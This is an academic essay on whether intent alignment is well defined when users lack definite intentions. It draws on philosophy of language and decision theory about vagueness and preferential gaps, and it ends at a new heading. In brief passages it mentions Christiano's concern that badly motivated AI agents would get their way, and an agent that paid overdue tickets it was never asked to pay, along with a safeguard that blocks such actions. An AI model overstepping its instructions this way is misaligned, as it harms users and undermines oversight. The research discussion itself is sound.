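# Is Intent Alignment Well Defined When Users Have No Definite Intention?

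## Intent alignment and the ways a request can leave something open

An AI system is intent-aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. The person the system acts for is its principal, here usually the user who typed the instruction. Intent alignment is one of several goals grouped under AI alignment, which people commonly explain as getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that this explanation leaves open what the system should match and whose values count. Intent alignment gives the fairly modest answer that the system should go by what its principal wants.

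This assumes that there is something the person wants. People often give an instruction without having settled every detail, and for some of those details there may be no fact about what they meant. The problem matters more now that AI systems work as agents, using tools to send emails, move money and delete files, instead of only writing replies as chatbots do. A user can ignore a bad reply but may be unable to recover a deleted folder.

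### Christiano's definition

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed calling an AI system aligned with its human operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He called this "alignment" at the time. By 2021, in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he had switched to the more specific term "intent alignment".

The definition covers motives but not competence. Christiano's model is a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. The assistant is no less aligned if they misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it without realising that H would mind. Knowing H better would make them a better assistant because they would make fewer mistakes, but their motives would be the same.

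Christiano limits intent alignment to motives because he thinks bad motives are the urgent part of the problem. Talking to Filan, he imagines machines doing virtually all the important cognitive work, as if there were ten bad employees for every human, and his best guess is that the machines would then get their way. He worries much less about an assistant who means well but buys the wrong fruit, though he grants that a well-meaning system could in principle make a catastrophic mistake.

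The fruit is his own example, and it illustrates how he wants the phrase "what H wants" to work: de dicto and not de re. These terms come from the philosophy of language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* introduces them with a sentence that W. V. Quine discussed in 1956, "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". This can mean that Ralph thinks there are spies, as most people do. Or it can mean that there is a particular person whom Ralph suspects, which would interest the FBI. The simplest account of the difference is one of scope, that is, of whether "someone" sits inside or outside the description of what Ralph believes. Christiano's definition splits in the same way:

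- De dicto: A is trying to bring it about that A does whatever H wants.
- De re: there is some particular thing that H wants, and A is trying to do that thing.

Suppose A thinks H likes apples and goes to the store to buy H some, but H prefers oranges. A is trying to do what H wants de dicto, with a false belief about what that is, but not de re, because H wants oranges and A is trying to buy apples. Christiano counts A as aligned. He allows that someone could defend a de re definition, but he likes it less because it would bring in many problems that he thinks are less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

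In the apple case, buying apples is a mistake because H prefers oranges. The de dicto reading handles such mistakes well. It is less clear how to apply that reading when H has never formed a preference that would make either purchase a mistake.

Part of Christiano's answer is that an aligned system also tries to follow H's preferences about how it finds out what H wants. Whether A should ask "apples or oranges?" depends on A's best guesses about how much the choice matters to H, how likely A is to be right without asking, and how annoying the question would be. A can still be aligned if it misjudges this, for instance by keeping quiet when H would have welcomed the question. Christiano called his definition of alignment extremely imprecise. He considered the phrase "what H wants" even more troublesome than "trying", and counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

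### Other things a system could aim at

The word "wants" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets for alignment in the simple case of one person and one system, and finds problems with each.

| Target | What the system does | Trouble that Gabriel raises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
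| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Many different goals fit the same behaviour, and people make bad choices |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to harm others |
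| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | Someone has to choose the values, and people disagree |

Gabriel favours the last of these, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. Christiano's "what H wants" overlaps with expressed intentions and both sorts of preference, and he does not choose between them in his definition.

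Gabriel mostly treats the gap between instruction and intention as an engineering problem, assuming that the user has an intention to be found. In a more cautious footnote, he draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom intentions belong to larger plans that people leave partial and fill in later. Gabriel infers that a fast-moving AI system could face choices on which explicit intentions give only incomplete guidance. Aligning the system with revealed preferences instead does not obviously help. As Gabriel notes, behaviour is good evidence only about choices that people actually face, so someone who has never had to choose between two things has revealed little about which they prefer.

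Seth Herd, who writes about which alignment targets developers are likely to pick, uses "intent alignment" more narrowly to mean alignment with personal, short-term intent, or following a particular person's instructions as that person meant them. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd describes the target as what one specific human says they want right now. He thinks developers already aim at something close to this, mixed with other training goals such as refusing harmful requests, because they probably wouldn't release a model that often ignored its users' instructions.

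The narrowing is partly a concession. In October 2025 Herd replied to a post called *intent alignment seems incoherent*, which objected that people have no unified intent for a machine to match. Herd agreed about the long term, because people "don't have much in the way of long-term intentions", but thought the short-term version was coherent, though not free of problems. The poster suspected that the short-term version would run into the same sort of trouble.

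### A request with five open details

A researcher preparing a product demo tells an AI agent with write access to her team's shared drive, "Clear out the old stuff before Friday's demo, but keep anything we might need."

She has not been especially careless. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that users can't realistically be expected to anticipate every detail an assistant will need. But the agent has to do something about every file, even if that means leaving it alone, and where the user's words don't determine what to do, something else will. The same paper describes an experiment with products matched on rating and price. Many language models were strongly susceptible to nudges, but explicit user profiles suppressed the effect.

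Consider first the order in which the agent deletes things. It can work through the folders alphabetically or begin with the largest. The researcher has said nothing about this and does not care. Her wish is settled and any order satisfies it, which is what indifference means here. (How to test for indifference is a harder matter than it looks.)

The old files include some recordings that belong to a colleague. The researcher wants to keep them and has promised the colleague that she will, but she forgot to say so in her request. Her wish to keep them is an unexpressed detail, meaning something she definitely wants but has not stated.

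The raw logs from 2024 take up a lot of room and nobody has opened them for a long time, though someone might conceivably need them to rerun an old analysis. The researcher has never thought about them. If someone brought them up, she would be torn, and she would not be happy to let a coin decide. Her preference is unresolved, because she is not indifferent but has not formed a wish either to keep the logs or to delete them.

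The researcher's intention to clear out old files is vague. It clearly covers a draft from five years ago and clearly excludes last week's slides. A 13-month-old planning document on the drive is a borderline case, because nothing she had in mind settles whether it counts as old. Her intention can leave this open without her feeling torn about the document, the way she would about the logs.

Finally, the drive holds the live customer database. The team created it years ago, so a very literal agent might take it for old stuff. The researcher didn't mention it and quite possibly didn't think of it, but the agent clearly must still leave it alone. Gabriel expects any system that grasps what people intend to know, without being told, not to destroy property during a mundane task.

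The researcher may have had neither the database nor the logs in mind when she spoke. Her other commitments, such as keeping the product running for its customers, determine what should happen to the database but not to the logs. So a detail is not necessarily open just because the user never thought about it. The contrast between deletion order, recordings and logs follows the distinction in *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) between underconstrained, underexpressed and indeterminate details.

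### Not knowing an intention, and there being none to know

Engineers tend to treat all such gaps as missing information. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) call a request underspecified when the request and its context are not enough to determine the sequence of actions the user intended. Several interpretations then fit, and the agent cannot tell which one the user meant. In one example, a user asks an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays some overdue tickets, which the user never asked it to do. Their safeguard checks each proposed action for supporting evidence in the context and blocks actions that rest on an arbitrary interpretation. On one benchmark, its error rate on misaligned actions was 2.1%, compared with 44.3% for a language model that judged the actions without such a framework.

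The safeguard assumes that the researcher intended one of the possible interpretations. That assumption fits the colleague's recordings, where she has an answer that the agent lacks, but it fits the logs badly. LaCroix makes a similar assumption in tracing misalignment to two sources: a system whose objective differs from the principal's true objective, and a difference in what the principal and the system know. If the agent could read the researcher's mind, the difference in knowledge would disappear. The agent would find the promise about the recordings, but no true objective for the logs.

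It might predict what she would say if asked. But she has not yet made that decision, so even a good prediction would not show what she meant when she gave the instruction.

Legal theorists have long known about cases like the logs. In the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a rule that bars vehicles from a park. The lawmakers had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and had decided that peace and quiet mattered more than letting those in. Then a child brings an electric toy car. Hart attributes such cases to two connected handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The lawmakers could not foresee everything that might come to the park, so they never weighed its quiet against this child's pleasure, and their aim was unfinished on that point. Although the rule still clearly bans ordinary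 cars, someone has to decide about the toy car, and that decision makes the aim more definite than it was.

Two terms help distinguish the lack of a definite intention from ignorance of what someone meant. An admissible reading of an instruction fills in everything the instruction leaves open without contradicting anything the user has settled. The determinate part of the instruction is the set of verdicts that all its admissible readings share.

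Apart from the order of deletion and any junk that plainly has to go, there are four items the agent can keep or delete: the recordings, the logs, the planning document and the database. This gives sixteen readings. What the researcher has settled rules out every reading that deletes the recordings or the database, leaving four admissible readings. All four keep the recordings and the database, so those verdicts belong to the determinate part. They differ on whether to keep the logs and the planning document.

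The agent starts with eight possible readings, because it knows from common sense to spare the database but has not heard about the promise. If it learns of the promise, four remain. More information about the researcher's intentions can't narrow these further, because all four are compatible with everything she has settled, so someone has to make a further decision to get to one.

A request with several admissible readings is not always a problem. If each order of deletion counts as a separate reading, there are many more readings, but the researcher is content with any order. From here on, intent is "indeterminate" only when there is no fact about which option the user meant because a preference is unresolved or an intention is vague. The cases of the logs and the planning document meet that condition.

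Christiano's definition requires the agent to be trying to do what the researcher wants. She wants something specific for the recordings and the database, which the agent may or may not find out, but she has no definite wish about the logs. The definition may therefore not apply to the logs, or it may fail for the whole instruction, since she gave it as one job. Or it may still apply to everything, because an agent can try, de dicto, to do whatever she wants even if she has no wish on some points. Whether intent alignment is well defined for users who have no definite intention depends on which of these is right.

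## Why speakers often have no definite intention on a point

Several philosophers of language argue that people routinely leave points unsettled in conversations that go perfectly well. The researcher's request was imprecise, but on this view a more careful speaker could also have left a gap like the one about the logs.

Their target is the simple model of communication, as MacFarlane (2020) calls it in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*. On this model, the speaker intends to get across a particular truth condition, a definite way the world would have to be for the remark to be true, and communication succeeds if and only if the hearer grasps it. MacFarlane finds the model in an 1896 letter by the logician Gottlob Frege. Frege thought that vague words such as "heap" had no meaning that logic could recognise, but that ordinary language works so long as speaker and hearer connect roughly the same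 thought with the whole sentence.

### The tall test tubes

MacFarlane tests this with the example of a chemist and her assistant looking at a row of eleven test tubes, ranging from 10 to 25 cm high. The chemist says, "The tall test tube contains hydrofluoric acid." The assistant can work out that she means the tallest one, because if only one tube in the row is tall, it has to be that one. He doesn't need to know how high a tube must be to count as tall, so Frege's answer works here.

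Suppose she says instead, "Some of the tall test tubes contain hydrofluoric acid." Her remark rules out the acid being only in the 22 cm tubes if she counts only tubes of 24 cm and over as tall, but not if she counts 21 cm tubes as tall. So the truth condition depends on where she draws the line, and the assistant can't tell where that is. Yet he seems to understand her, which he would not if she had said "snurg" instead of "tall".

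One might reply that both of them speak English and know what "tall" means. Epistemicists, who hold that vague words have sharp boundaries nobody can locate, develop this reply. They say that the habits of the whole community fix a cutoff for "tall", and that two people can share the resulting meaning without either knowing where the cutoff lies. They support this with Tyler Burge's example of a patient who claims to have arthritis in the thigh. When told that arthritis is a disease of the joints, the patient admits to having been wrong about arthritis, which suggests that the patient meant the same thing by the word as everyone else.

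MacFarlane grants all this for the sake of argument. He objects that the shared meaning of "tall" still allows many uses, and a speaker can adopt different ones on different occasions. The same children can be tall for American third-graders and not tall for human beings. On the simple model, the assistant has to recognise which use the chemist has adopted today, and he cannot work this out from knowing the English word, because its meaning is consistent with all of them.

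The word "this" gives a clearer example. A chemist says "I want you to clean this test tube" without pointing at anything. Communication has failed, and if she had no particular tube in mind, she hasn't meant anything. MacFarlane imagines her defending herself as an epistemicist would. She says that she can't tell which tube it is, but that by "this test tube" she means this test tube, and her assistant understands her because he knows what the words mean. The defence is absurd, because only the speaker can settle which nearby object "this" refers to, and if she hasn't, the habits of other English speakers won't settle it for her.

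So with both words, the shared meaning doesn't fully determine what the speaker is saying. But with "tall" this usually does no harm. Suppose someone looks at a group of children and says that they are tall. MacFarlane suggests that if we asked whether the speaker meant tall for third-graders in this country, this city or this school, the answer would probably be, "I don't know, I didn't really have any of those specifically in mind." He also doubts that a more definite answer would report anything the speaker had intended beforehand. We don't fault the speaker for lacking a specific comparison the way we would fault the chemist for having no test tube in mind.

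Choosing a comparison group would not by itself settle the threshold for a word like "old" or "tall". In Delia Graff Fara's example, someone who calls the 20-year-old Rover old for a dog may be marvelling at how long he has lived, while someone who says the same of the 14-year-old Fido may only mean that he is past his prime. The comparison is with dogs both times, but the threshold for "old" differs. In Keith DeRose's example, a film director who shouts "Get me something tall!" wants an object about 14 to 16 feet tall to balance a shot. No comparison group seems to be involved, since an object of that height might be rather short for a tree.

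In MacFarlane's view, replacing true and false with degrees of truth doesn't help, because it makes the hearer's job harder. There are only four ways to sort two objects into tall and not tall, but uncountably many ways to give each a degree of tallness between 0 and 1.

The other repair, adapted from Robert Stalnaker, is to read the chemist as saying that there is acid in some of the tubes above the height, whatever it may be, that counts as tall here. This kind of reading works well when someone hears a voice through a wall and says "That is either Zsa Zsa Gabor or Elizabeth Anscombe", because everyone knows that "that" refers to whoever is talking. But if it worked for "tall", it should also work for "clean this test tube", which would become "clean whichever tube I mean by 'this'". That doesn't help when she means none of them. The reading requires a fact about what "whatever it may be"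 refers to, and people don't ordinarily suppose that there is such a fact about the height at which test tubes become tall. Christiano's de dicto phrase, "whatever H wants", has a similar structure, and it is easiest to apply when there is something H wants.

### Meaning a range

The problem extends beyond vague words. Jeffrey King, a philosopher at Rutgers, has collected many examples of what he calls "felicitous underspecification". In *Précis of felicitous underspecification* (2024), he considers expressions whose conventional meaning must be supplemented by context, such as "he", "those" and "tall". He claims that all of them have acceptable uses in which the context provides a range of candidate interpretations and nothing selects one.

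King's surfing example really happened. He was out with a friend, Glenn, and noticed that some surfers in an ill-defined group to the south were getting incredible rides. "Those guys are good," he said. He had no exact set of people in mind, and nothing else about the situation picked one out, but Glenn had no trouble with the remark. In MacFarlane's retelling, one candidate group includes Zeke but not Sid, while another includes Sid but not Zeke. In another of King's examples, someone planning a wedding in California says, "Let's go with a local firm." "Local" could mean in the town, the county or some larger area, and the speaker may have intended none of these in particular.

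King doesn't think every underspecified remark succeeds. In an interview, 3:16's *Jeffrey King and Felicitous Underspecifications*, he contrasts the remark about the surfers with saying "He looks fit" from a pier overlooking about a hundred swimmers. If the audience can't tell which swimmer the speaker means, the remark fails. He thinks the surfing remark succeeds partly because the purposes of the conversation don't require a unique group. The speaker's intention rules out candidates outside a certain range but doesn't single out one within it.

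King also proposes that hearers accept, roughly, the weakest claim built from the candidate meanings that answers the question under discussion as well as any stronger one would. Suppose Perez owns one car and leases another, and somebody asks how Cindy got to her interview. From the answer "By borrowing Perez's car," the person asking learns that she borrowed one of the two cars, which is all they wanted to know.

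*Underspecification and Communication* (Buchanan, 2024) restates a similar puzzle that Ray Buchanan posed in 2010. Chet is getting ready for a party and tells Tim, "Every beer is in the bucket." He obviously means only some of the world's beers. He might mean the ones they bought at the bodega, the ones they will serve at the party, or the ones in the apartment, and these need not be the same beers. Buchanan argues that Chet can't reasonably intend Tim to settle on one of these readings and reject the others, since neither his words nor the situation would allow Tim to do it. Tim doesn't need to choose, because any of several readings would serve him well enough, and Chet would probably agree to any of them if asked.

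In 2010 Buchanan concluded that Chet means a type of proposition, with many members, and that Tim understands him by entertaining at least one of them. MacFarlane objects that this leaves it unclear what Chet and Tim have agreed on. Suppose Tim and Zeke both nod, but Tim is thinking of the beers from the bodega and Zeke of the beers for the party. No single claim has become common ground between them. MacFarlane prefers to keep a single content that is partly practical because it includes plans for where to draw lines. Buchanan replies that a hearer could not identify the right plan among so many slightly different ones. He now thinks that in these cases there may be no unique thing that the speaker asserts, and he criticizes the standard models of conversation for requiring one.

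King and Buchanan also differ on why speakers lack a definite intention. King stresses that the conversation doesn't need anything more exact. In *Felicitous Underspecification* (2024), a review of King's book of the same name, Buchanan replies that this can't be the full explanation, because people can only reasonably intend what they think they can achieve. He uses the same point against King's rule. If there are fifteen candidates, a speaker is no more likely to have had the combination of all fifteen in mind than the combination of the first twelve.

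### When the hearer has to act

An instruction isn't true or false, but people can carry it out or fail to, so the simple model extends to instructions fairly easily. The hearer has to grasp what the speaker would count as carrying the instruction out. The difficulty also extends to instructions, since "Get me something tall!" is itself an instruction and "Let's go with a local firm" is close to one.

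A hearer who has to act can leave a point open only until he acts. If the chemist says that some of the tall tubes contain hydrofluoric acid, the assistant can put on gloves and never form a view about whether the third tube in the row is tall. If she tells him to throw out the tall tubes, he must either throw out the third tube or leave it in the rack. King's "one or the other" lets a hearer believe that Cindy borrowed one of two cars, but it doesn't help the assistant decide what to do with the tube, or an agent decide whether to keep or delete the logs.

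Often one action fits every candidate reading of an instruction. A firm in the town itself is local on any reading of "local", and an assistant asked to fetch a tall test tube can bring the tallest. The readings call for different actions when the only good firm is at the far end of the county, or when the instruction covers all the tall tubes and someone has to decide whether the third one counts as tall. Doing more than was asked sometimes avoids the problem. MacFarlane mentions that an assistant who is afraid to ask which tube the chemist means by "this" may wash them all, so that the chemist gets her clean tube even though communication has failed. This works because washing a few extra tubes does little harm, whereas deleting a few extra files may do more.

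The researcher's instruction contains several expressions of this kind. "Old" behaves like "tall". "Anything we might need" resembles "every beer" in that it could cover what the presenters might need on Friday or what anyone on the team might need later. She may not have intended either in particular, and for most of the drive the difference doesn't matter. It matters for the logs, which nobody needs for the demo but somebody might conceivably want next year. Two assistants could both say "sure" to her, as Tim and Zeke did to Chet, and end up with different files on the drive.

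A speaker might not know in advance what would satisfy them. Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies, whom MacFarlane quotes, describe someone at a conference who asks a stranger, "Where are you from?" He may not have decided whether he wants to hear about the stranger's current job, graduate school or hometown, and he will decide whether the reply answers his question after he hears it. This is harmless in small talk, but someone who delegates a task this way finds out what counts as success when the task is already done.

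### Doubts about the examples

Some philosophers think that King has found less indeterminacy than he claims. In *Is there such a thing as felicitous underspecification?*, Speaks (2024) accepts that the remarks sound fine but suggests ways to explain them without felicitous underspecification. He argues that the alternative is better for some examples, though he says he is trying more to offer new options than to prove the point. Two other commentaries are mainly about how King explains the phenomenon. *Specificity and what is meant* (2024) accepts that felicitous underspecification is fairly common in ordinary speech but finds shortcomings in his explanation of how people handle it, and *Metasemantics, context, and felicitous underspecification* raises worries about the interpretive mechanisms he proposes. King stands by his thesis in *Responses to Speaks, Stojnić and Szabó* (2024).

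Roberts (2024), in *Anaphora resolution vs. supplementation*, treats most of King's cases as anaphora, in which an expression picks up something already available in the conversation, as a pronoun does, and the hearer has to resolve it as the speaker intends. What the expression picks up can be indefinite. Suppose a speaker says, "One of the neighborhood raccoons got into my garbage last night. It made a mess." There are four raccoons in the neighbourhood and the speaker has no idea which one did it, but the speaker can still use "it" correctly, because it stands for whichever raccoon got in.

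This seems right for many examples. In one of King's, people know that Jamie took a holiday in May, July or September, and somebody says that he went to Costa Rica. King takes the past tense to be underspecified between the three months. But Jamie travelled in a particular month, and nobody in the conversation knows or cares which. They are ignorant of a fact, and examples like this don't support the idea that there is sometimes no fact about what a speaker meant.

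I find her treatment of the surfers less convincing as a way of removing the indeterminacy.

 

Roberts takes "those guys" to stand for the nearest group of surfers in the indicated direction, and compares the remark with "Please sweep up the sugar", said after a spill in the kitchen. Nobody knows how many grains there are or where they all are, but the request seems clear enough. The comparison works partly because sweeping a little too widely does no harm. Suppose King had handed Glenn some free passes and said, "Give these to those guys." If Zeke is sitting at the edge of the group, Glenn can't tell from "the nearest group in that direction" whether Zeke should get one. Roberts says that people regularly allow some vagueness about who belongs to a group. So her dispute with King is largely about whether to call the remark underspecified, and settling it in her favor wouldn't help Glenn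 decide whether to give Zeke a pass.

She sets aside adjectives like "tall", saying she has nothing substantive to add about them, so her argument doesn't cover MacFarlane's test tubes or the researcher's "old". She agrees with King about "Perez's car", and compares it with someone who says "I broke my arm" without implying that he has only one. She also accepts that in some cases it doesn't matter which candidate the hearer chooses. Those cases are mostly harmless to an agent, because the speaker is indifferent between the candidates.

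The remaining cases are mainly borderline cases of words like "old" and "tall", the edges of loosely indicated groups, and phrases like "local" or "anything we might need" when their possible meanings call for different actions. Even in these cases, a speaker who didn't mean to communicate anything definite may still want something definite. Buchanan's argument is about what a speaker can expect a hearer to recover, and Chet might know exactly which beers he cares about but have no hope of conveying that in six words. His wish would then be an unexpressed detail, like the researcher's wish to keep her colleague's recordings.

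## Indifference and unresolved preference

Suppose the researcher has no hidden wish. The agent asks whether she has any preference about the order in which it deletes the old files, and then whether she has any preference about the 2024 logs. She answers "Not really" both times, but she doesn't care about the order and is torn about the logs. She will have no complaint if the agent deletes the files in alphabetical order, but she may well have one if it deletes the logs.

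Both cases involve a gap in a partial plan, in Bratman's sense. Ram and colleagues distinguish them by whether the user needs to settle the detail at all. In the case of the logs, the researcher would accept some proposals and reject others if she saw them, forming the missing part of her wish as she did so.

The word "indifferent" tends to hide this. Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that one might call anyone who lacks a preference in a trivial choice indifferent, whereas decision theorists reserve the word for someone who considers two things equally preferable. The researcher is indifferent about the logs only in the looser sense.

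### Decided and undecided plans

The philosopher Allan Gibbard draws the contrast formally, and MacFarlane takes up his approach in an account of vague words. A hyperplan is a plan that covers every possible circumstance and leaves nothing undecided. Nobody has one, since even someone who plans to pull over if they see a tornado from the highway hasn't decided how fast to pull over or where. But we can represent an ordinary plan by the set of all the hyperplans compatible with it. Making up one's mind then means ruling some of them out.

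In Gibbard's version, a hyperplan assigns to each circumstance a set of permissible options, which may have more than one member. MacFarlane illustrates this with two people buying toothpaste:

- The undecided buyer's state contains some hyperplans that permit only Crest and others that permit only Colgate.
- The indifferent buyer's state contains only hyperplans that permit both.

The indifferent buyer has decided that either brand will do, so she disagrees with anyone who insists on Crest. The undecided buyer does not disagree with them, because she might still come to insist on Crest herself.

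Like the indifferent buyer, the researcher doesn't care about the order of deletion. Every hyperplan compatible with her state permits every order, so the agent can't pick one that conflicts with a decision she might go on to make. But some of her hyperplans permit only keeping the logs and others permit only deleting them, so whatever the agent does with the logs will conflict with some of her hyperplans. (Others may permit both, since she could think it over and conclude that the logs don't matter.) This is why the agent may make any choice when she is indifferent, but not when her preference is unresolved. The possible orders of deletion also needn't count as separate readings of her request, because a single reading can permit them all.

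MacFarlane has two doubts about indifferent hyperplans. First, a plan arguably has to select a course of action, and "flip a coin" is itself a course of action, different from being content with either brand. Second, if an indifferent hyperplan is one on which both options are permissible, Gibbard has described it in normative terms, although he wanted to use plans to explain normative judgments. MacFarlane can leave the matter open because he needs only indecision to account for vague words. The second doubt is serious for Gibbard's project, but it matters less if we only want to describe what a user has settled, since we can then take the notion of permission for granted.

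### The small-improvement test

Hyperplans describe the difference but don't provide a way to detect it. To detect it, philosophers use a test that goes back to a 1954 remark by the statistician Leonard Savage. Ronald de Sousa turned the remark into an argument in 1974, and Ruth Chang has since defended the argument most extensively. In her example, someone compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher and finds neither better. If the two careers were exactly equal, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary should make the legal career better, but it doesn't seem to.

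To run the test on the logs, let K be keeping them and D deleting them. Let D+ be deleting them and also receiving a $5 credit from the storage provider. "D+ ≻ D" means that the researcher prefers D+ to D, and "D ~ K" means that she is indifferent between D and K. Suppose that she still can't choose once she hears about the credit. The argument then runs as follows:

1. She prefers neither K to D nor D to K.
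2. D+ ≻ D, because she would rather have the $5 than not.
3. She does not prefer D+ to K.
4. If D ~ K, then D+ ≻ K. This follows from step 2 if her preferences obey a rule called PI-transitivity: whenever x ≻ y and y ~ z, then x ≻ z.
5. So it is not the case that D ~ K.

She has a preferential gap between keeping the logs and deleting them. If the credit had instead led her to say, "Oh, in that case delete them," the natural conclusion would be that she had been indifferent.

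The second conclusion may be wrong, because she might have been leaning slightly towards deletion, or her gap might have been so narrow that $5 was enough to close it. It helps to test the reverse as well, by offering $5 for keeping the logs. If she chooses whichever option earns the credit, any leaning or gap is worth less to her than $5, and an agent can reasonably treat her as indifferent. The bonus also has to be large enough for her to care about. She may not bother to switch from alphabetical order to save a tenth of a second, but that wouldn't show that she was torn about the order.

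Gaps can occur in both grave and trivial choices. Bales and his co-authors imagine someone who can save either their mother from a flood or their father from an avalanche. The government offers free grief counselling only to relatives of flood victims. If they save their father, they can get free counselling for their mother's death, but it would be strange to treat this small bonus as a reason to save him. In a trivial case, two people can't decide between bowling and a picnic, and then learn that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. They would prefer the picnic at the old fare, but the increase needn't commit them to bowling.

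Bales and colleagues also give a reason to expect gaps in preferences that doesn't depend on hard choices. People can perform only a finite number of computations in a lifetime, but their actions have infinitely many possible outcomes, so nobody could have a coherent preference over all of them. For most of the files on her drive, for example, the researcher has probably never compared keeping them with deleting them.

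### Explanations of the gap

The test doesn't show why someone has a gap. Joseph Raz, who compares a career in law with one as a clarinettist, holds that such options are incommensurable: neither is better, they are not equally good, and their values don't compare in any other way. Chang thinks they do compare, but by a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she calls being on a par. John Broome has suggested that the source is vagueness. On his account, "better than" has borderline cases, as "tall" does, so it can be indeterminate whether the legal career is better.

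All three are mainly claims about value, but each has a counterpart for preferences. The researcher may have no ranking of K and D, may regard them as on a par, or may be a borderline case of someone who prefers to keep the logs. These differences matter less to the agent than to philosophers, because in each case there is no definite fact that she wants the logs kept or that she wants them deleted.

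Donald Regan argues that a fully rational person would never judge both that neither option is better and that adding a small bonus to one would not change this. They should judge only that they are uncertain whether one option is better or the two are equally good. If the researcher's hesitation is of this kind, there might be an answer about the logs that neither she nor the agent knows.

### The assumption of transitivity

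Step 4 of the argument assumes PI-transitivity, but Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* shows that one can just as easily assume completeness instead. Completeness is also an axiom of standard decision theory, and it requires that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If the researcher's preferences are complete, she must be indifferent between K and D, since she prefers neither. But she prefers D+ to D and does not prefer D+ to K, so PI-transitivity fails. Her answers are consistent with giving up either principle, so one needs an independent reason to reject completeness rather than PI-transitivity.

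A standard reason for keeping transitivity is the money pump, in which someone with cyclic preferences pays a little for each of a series of trades and ends up with what they started with. Raleigh observes that money-pump arguments for transitivity assume completeness, so we can't use them to decide which of the two to give up. He has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice.

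van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly how much the test needs. They prove that a small improvement establishes a gap between the original two options if and only if PI-transitivity holds among the three options involved. An observer who knows only the answers in steps 1 to 3 can't exclude a ranking that is complete and free of cycles of strict preference. With such a ranking there is still a best option, in the sense of one that is at least as good as each of the others, so the answers don't by themselves rule out choosing optimally.

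A weaker assumption, Suzumura consistency, forbids any cycle containing at least one strict preference. It implies that some pair among the three options is unranked, but not necessarily the original pair. The researcher could be indifferent between keeping the logs and simply deleting them, but have no ranking between keeping them and deleting them for $5. This would be rather odd, but the test can't exclude it.

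These possibilities would be easier to set aside if people's choices were reliably transitive. Raleigh cites an empirical study by Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter suggesting that a significant majority of people violate transitivity in hard cases. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) also finds departures from completeness and transitivity together in data on choice under uncertainty, whereas established theories usually relax only one of them. So when a small bonus doesn't sway the researcher, she probably has a gap in her preferences, but she might be indifferent in an intransitive way. The agent has a reason to infer a gap if she says she is torn, and indifference if she says she really couldn't care less.

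### An experiment with gambles

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tried to measure gaps in people's preferences by giving them a way to report them. Participants compared gambles on whether the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One reference gamble paid $9 if it wasn't and $11 if it was, and the other paid $14 or $2. Participants compared each reference gamble with 25 gambles. For each pair, they could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. In a separate part of the experiment, they had to pick one gamble in each of the same 50 comparisons.

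Paying people for honestly saying "I don't know" is difficult. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and then choose a gamble for them based on those tastes. The algorithm ignored "I don't know" answers, so a participant who guessed instead risked giving it false information.

Of the 639 participants, 39% answered "I don't know" at least once. This answer was rare, making up 2.1% of answers for one reference gamble and 3.3% for the other, compared with 4.5% for indifference. Those who gave it did so 3.3 times in 50 on average, and nobody did so more than 17 times.

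Participants seem to have understood the difference between indifference and "I don't know." When a gamble appeared against itself, 93% reported indifference and less than 1% said "I don't know." They tended to report indifference between gambles with similar payoffs and to say "I don't know" about gambles further apart. In a further treatment with 200 new participants, Nielsen and Rigotti withheld some payoffs and wrote others as complicated formulas, and the share who said "I don't know" at least once rose to 76%. This shows that people will say "I don't know" when they have reason to, but many of these participants didn't know what the gambles would pay, which is different from having no preference.

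Uncertainty about the dictionary explains little of the main result. When other participants learned the exact probability of a verb, 37% still reported at least one gap. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness comes from imprecise tastes.

The forced choices suggest that people also have gaps in their preferences that they don't notice. In 14% of the cases where participants had stated a strict preference, they picked the other gamble when they had to choose. These reversals were most common for the pairs that other participants said they couldn't rank, with a correlation of about 0.8. If every reversal counts as a sign of a gap, 98% of participants had at least one. But that count is generous, since people also make mistakes and choose somewhat at random, and Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that their data can't separate such randomness from a real gap. Forced choices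 also violated transitivity more often, 4.0% of the time compared with 1.7% for the strict preferences that people stated when they were free to say "I don't know". Some apparent intransitivity may therefore come from making people choose when they have no preference.

Nielsen and Rigotti take the answer "I don't know how I rank" these gambles to mean that the person has no ranking, but someone who had a ranking and couldn't make it out, as on Regan's view, would give the same answer.

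### From gambles to instructions

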